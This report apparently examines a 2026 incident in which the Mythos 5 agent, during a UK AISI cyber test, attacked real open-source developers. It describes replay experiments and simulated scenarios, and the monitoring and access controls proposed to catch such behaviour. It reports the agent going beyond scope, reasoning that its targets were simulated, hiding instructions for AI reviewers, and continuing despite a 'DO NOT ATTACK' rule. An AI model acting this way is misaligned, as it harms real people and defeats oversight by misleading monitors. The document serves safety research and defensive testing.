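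The Australian government addressed testers more directly on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, written mainly for the senior leaders who authorise higher-risk tests. It covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have reduced the model's safeguards. AISI's July evaluation met nearly all of those conditions.

Its first recommendation is threat modelling, which means working out before a test how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. For an agent with an open connection to GitHub, a list of possible misuses would soon have included posting malicious code. Australian officials also caution against relying solely on prompts, as AISI had in July, or on a model's built-in safeguards.

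The guidance does not cover agents in everyday use, for which Australia has separate advice. Controls that work well in a test are much harder to apply to these agents. A company that uses a coding agent usually wants it to submit pull requests and answer comments on GitHub, so the company can't block those actions. It has to rely more on the agent's restraint and on a monitor that can tell dishonest pull requests from honest ones.

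## October to December: whether a monitor would catch such behaviour

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of what Mythos 5 had done in July. AISI's paper and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) are mainly about the model's alignment, but they are also relevant to whether a monitor like the one AISI had just installed would catch a similar attack. Mythos 5 had written down reasons for attacking the two developers, and an agent's false reasons can mislead a monitor that reads them.

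XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two investigations. Both found, using different methods, that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved much better. The two groups shared findings as they worked, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

### Replaying the attack

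Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the most serious run at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code. They used compaction to summarise the agent's work so far, edited the summary, and had the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up realistic replies to the agent's commands, using details from the original transcript where it could.

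The agent had called the developers "personas" in its summary, which made real people sound like characters in the exercise. The researchers replaced such words in every version. They then made up to 16 further edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In one edit, they added a warning that the attack would affect real people. In another, they added that nothing in the range installed the maintainer's software, so the attack would not even lead to the flag.

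Even with the extra information from all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four edits were enough on average for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

The researchers next added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the agent to undo what it had already done to the developers. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

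Two details of the set-up make these results slightly less damning. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The edited summary also still listed the malicious pull request among the next steps, so it contradicted itself. A careful agent would have stopped to resolve the contradiction, but ignoring one part of a contradictory summary is less serious than disobeying a clear rule in the original prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a tester would usually put such a rule in the prompt.

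Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 often went ahead with the attack even though, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

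Models that did stop typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place. In July, those would have included the bug report with its hidden instructions, so even if an agent stops an attack partway, someone else may have to undo what it has already done.

### What Mythos 5 believed

In August, AISI could not tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. The October results make an honest mistake look less likely, because the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were poor.

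Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI or a planted character, but a human who codes with Claude would have one too. In 12% of answers, it cited the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation, although the year really was 2026.

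Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found supported the view that let the agent carry on, which was that the maintainer was not real. Random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave more clearly invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models did. AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning" and thinks the likely motive was to complete the task.

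Anthropic had found a similar pattern in September, when it studied the separate incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. It showed each piece of output from that run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model that were not carrying out an attack. They classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

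This does not prove that Mythos 5 was lying to itself or to anyone reading its reasoning, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. But its answers depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as private. Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from what it represented internally.

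Anthropic had reported a related finding in the Mythos 5 system card, its published account of the model's testing. The model sometimes took reckless actions for a user, and the same kind of internal analysis indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

The evidence suggests that the model had no settled belief about whether its target was real, and that its stated view changed with the question and the needs of its task. Asking the agent therefore won't tell a monitor whether a target is real.

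### The 100 simulated scenarios

To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers measured how far the model went towards a supply-chain attack on a third party, from looking into a possible target to trying to deliver malicious code.

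| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back | Stated that its tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
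| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The 60% for Mythos 5 is far above the rate in the July evaluation, where the agent attacked the developers in one of 43 runs. This is less surprising because every simulated run started after the permitted routes had apparently failed. The July agent took many hours to reach that point, and agents in other runs may never have reached it. The figure is therefore a better guide to what Mythos 5 does when it is stuck than to how often an ordinary run goes wrong.

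A low rate can also make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might try where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 samples before using all its turns, and might have gone further if compaction had freed up space.

The result for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, is the hardest to interpret because the model usually stated, correctly, that the outputs of its commands were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions even in a simulation.

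### Judging reasons, judging actions and blocking access

Anthropic's September study gives the clearest example of monitors that judged an agent's reasons. It tested new "offline" monitors, which review an agent's written reasoning after the fact, on the company's own incidents. The monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk, but they caught the other incidents.

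AISI's October paper mentions this missed detection, which involved Anthropic's monitor in a different incident. AISI tested models, not monitors, in its investigation, so its results don't show how its own monitor would have handled the July attack. They do show that Mythos 5 produces the kind of reasoning that misled Anthropic's monitor.

A monitor that flags an agent only when it acknowledges possible harm would also miss many attacks. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 40% of the samples in which it attacked. Testers who see only a summary of the reasoning may also see refusals that the agent never made. Järviniemi and colleagues found apparent refusals to continue in 15% to 45% of the summarised transcripts, depending on the model, and think the summarising model wrote them. A monitor could treat such a refusal as real while the agent carried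 on attacking.

The agent's reasoning is still worth reading, since in July it included the plan to delay Lena Brandt's endorsement. A monitor should look for such plans and give no weight to the agent's claim that its targets are simulated. OpenAI found such claims in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out. In December, AISI reported more generally that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

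A monitor can avoid being swayed by an agent's excuses by judging only its commands and their results. AISI's investigation included a small demonstration of this, though for a different purpose. Researchers gave Opus 5 the commands and results from 25 replayed runs, without Mythos 5's reasoning, and asked whether this evidence supported a link between the maintainer and the test. Opus 5 found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. As its attack went on in the same replays, Mythos 5 said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated.

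Opus 5's task was easier than a live monitor's, because it answered one narrow question after the runs had ended. It had also made invalid arguments about the maintainer when it was itself being questioned. This suggests that a monitor can benefit from having no task of its own to finish, even if it is no more capable than the agent.

Searching for concrete traces also works on past runs. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The search found all four known incidents again, including the PyPI attack, and no others as severe. AISI could do the same in its own audit, because a web address stays in the record whatever the agent wrote about it.

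Some breaches are simple enough to catch with a list of forbidden addresses. XenoSpectrum reports that the instructions for ten Mythos 5 runs in July mistakenly put the network needed for the solution off limits, and that the agent tried to attack it anyway in seven of those runs. A monitor with the same instructions would have wrongly flagged the route to the solution as a breach. Several such alarms in a row would still have led AISI's staff to the error in the prompt.

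Deception is harder to judge from a single action. Lena Brandt's comment praising the code looks harmless unless the monitor has evidence that the same agent wrote both the comment and the code, so the monitor has to track the agent's actions across accounts and over many hours.

An agent may also target the monitor. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight other Mythos 5 runs Anthropic examined, the agent expected an AI to review its code and tried to hide instructions for the reviewer. A monitor built on a language model reads the same text and could be vulnerable to the same trick.

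Once a monitor detects a breach, it should stop the agent, because a warning becomes less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI run with a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

XenoSpectrum also reports that the agent in the worst July run kept attacking until it reached its token limit. If so, the attack may have ended before AISI shut the evaluation down. That is compatible with AISI's statement that it ended every run within an hour.

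Anthropic had more success with live monitors, which can block an action during a run. It reported that its new ones catch these behaviours reliably. The cyber classifiers on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. AISI can't rely on those classifiers in tests that require turning them off, but the monitor AISI added also runs while the agent is working.

Blocking access outright is the strongest of these protections for a test like July's, but only if the block is actually in place. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Testers can check for an open connection before a run by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine, and can set an alarm for any connection that gets through later.

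When an agent needs some access, the tester should judge it first by its actions and use its reasoning as extra evidence. The same applies outside testing when models complete long tasks without supervision, which AISI says is increasingly common.

### Two explanations for the newer models' results

Later Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenarios. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it can't rule out that the models held back because they recognised that their behaviour was being tested.

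AISI has good reason to be cautious. While working on the scenarios, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of samples that it might be in an alignment test. The later Anthropic models considered this much more often. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay of the July attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its greater awareness that it might be in a test may partly explain why.

Anthropic supports its view with evidence that AISI could not collect. In its September study, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, though it found no single root cause. It also examined whether training rewards a model for reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, an idea close to one AISI later raised. Anthropic saw biased reasoning in its training records, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which counts against a direct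 reward for it. AISI acknowledges that it lacked the training details needed to test its own idea.

Both explanations could be partly true, and the size of the improvement is uncertain. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of samples or fewer. The large gap between the newer models' rates in the two simulations is a reason not to treat either rate as a forecast of real use.

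AISI and Anthropic disagree mostly about how far to trust the newer models, but a tester can choose controls without settling that. If AISI is right to worry about test awareness, it would be a mistake to loosen the controls because a model did well in a simulation. If Anthropic is right about training, the controls will have fewer harmful actions to catch, though Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took some in Anthropic's test.

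Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated hacking challenges, and much of it relies on what the models wrote about themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot verify those statements and do not know how far the results apply to other kinds of work. But they advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 wrote the same in July when the people involved were real.

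### METR's independent review

AISI ran the July test and Anthropic built the model, so both had a stake in the explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it was analysing its own incidents and AISI's in depth. By 9 September, it had also signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview staff, who may share confidential information.

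When the October investigations came out, METR had not yet reviewed the AISI incident, but AISI was sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" with it. The paper describes METR's task only as an independent review, so it is unclear whether METR will examine AISI's monitoring and response as well as the model's behaviour.
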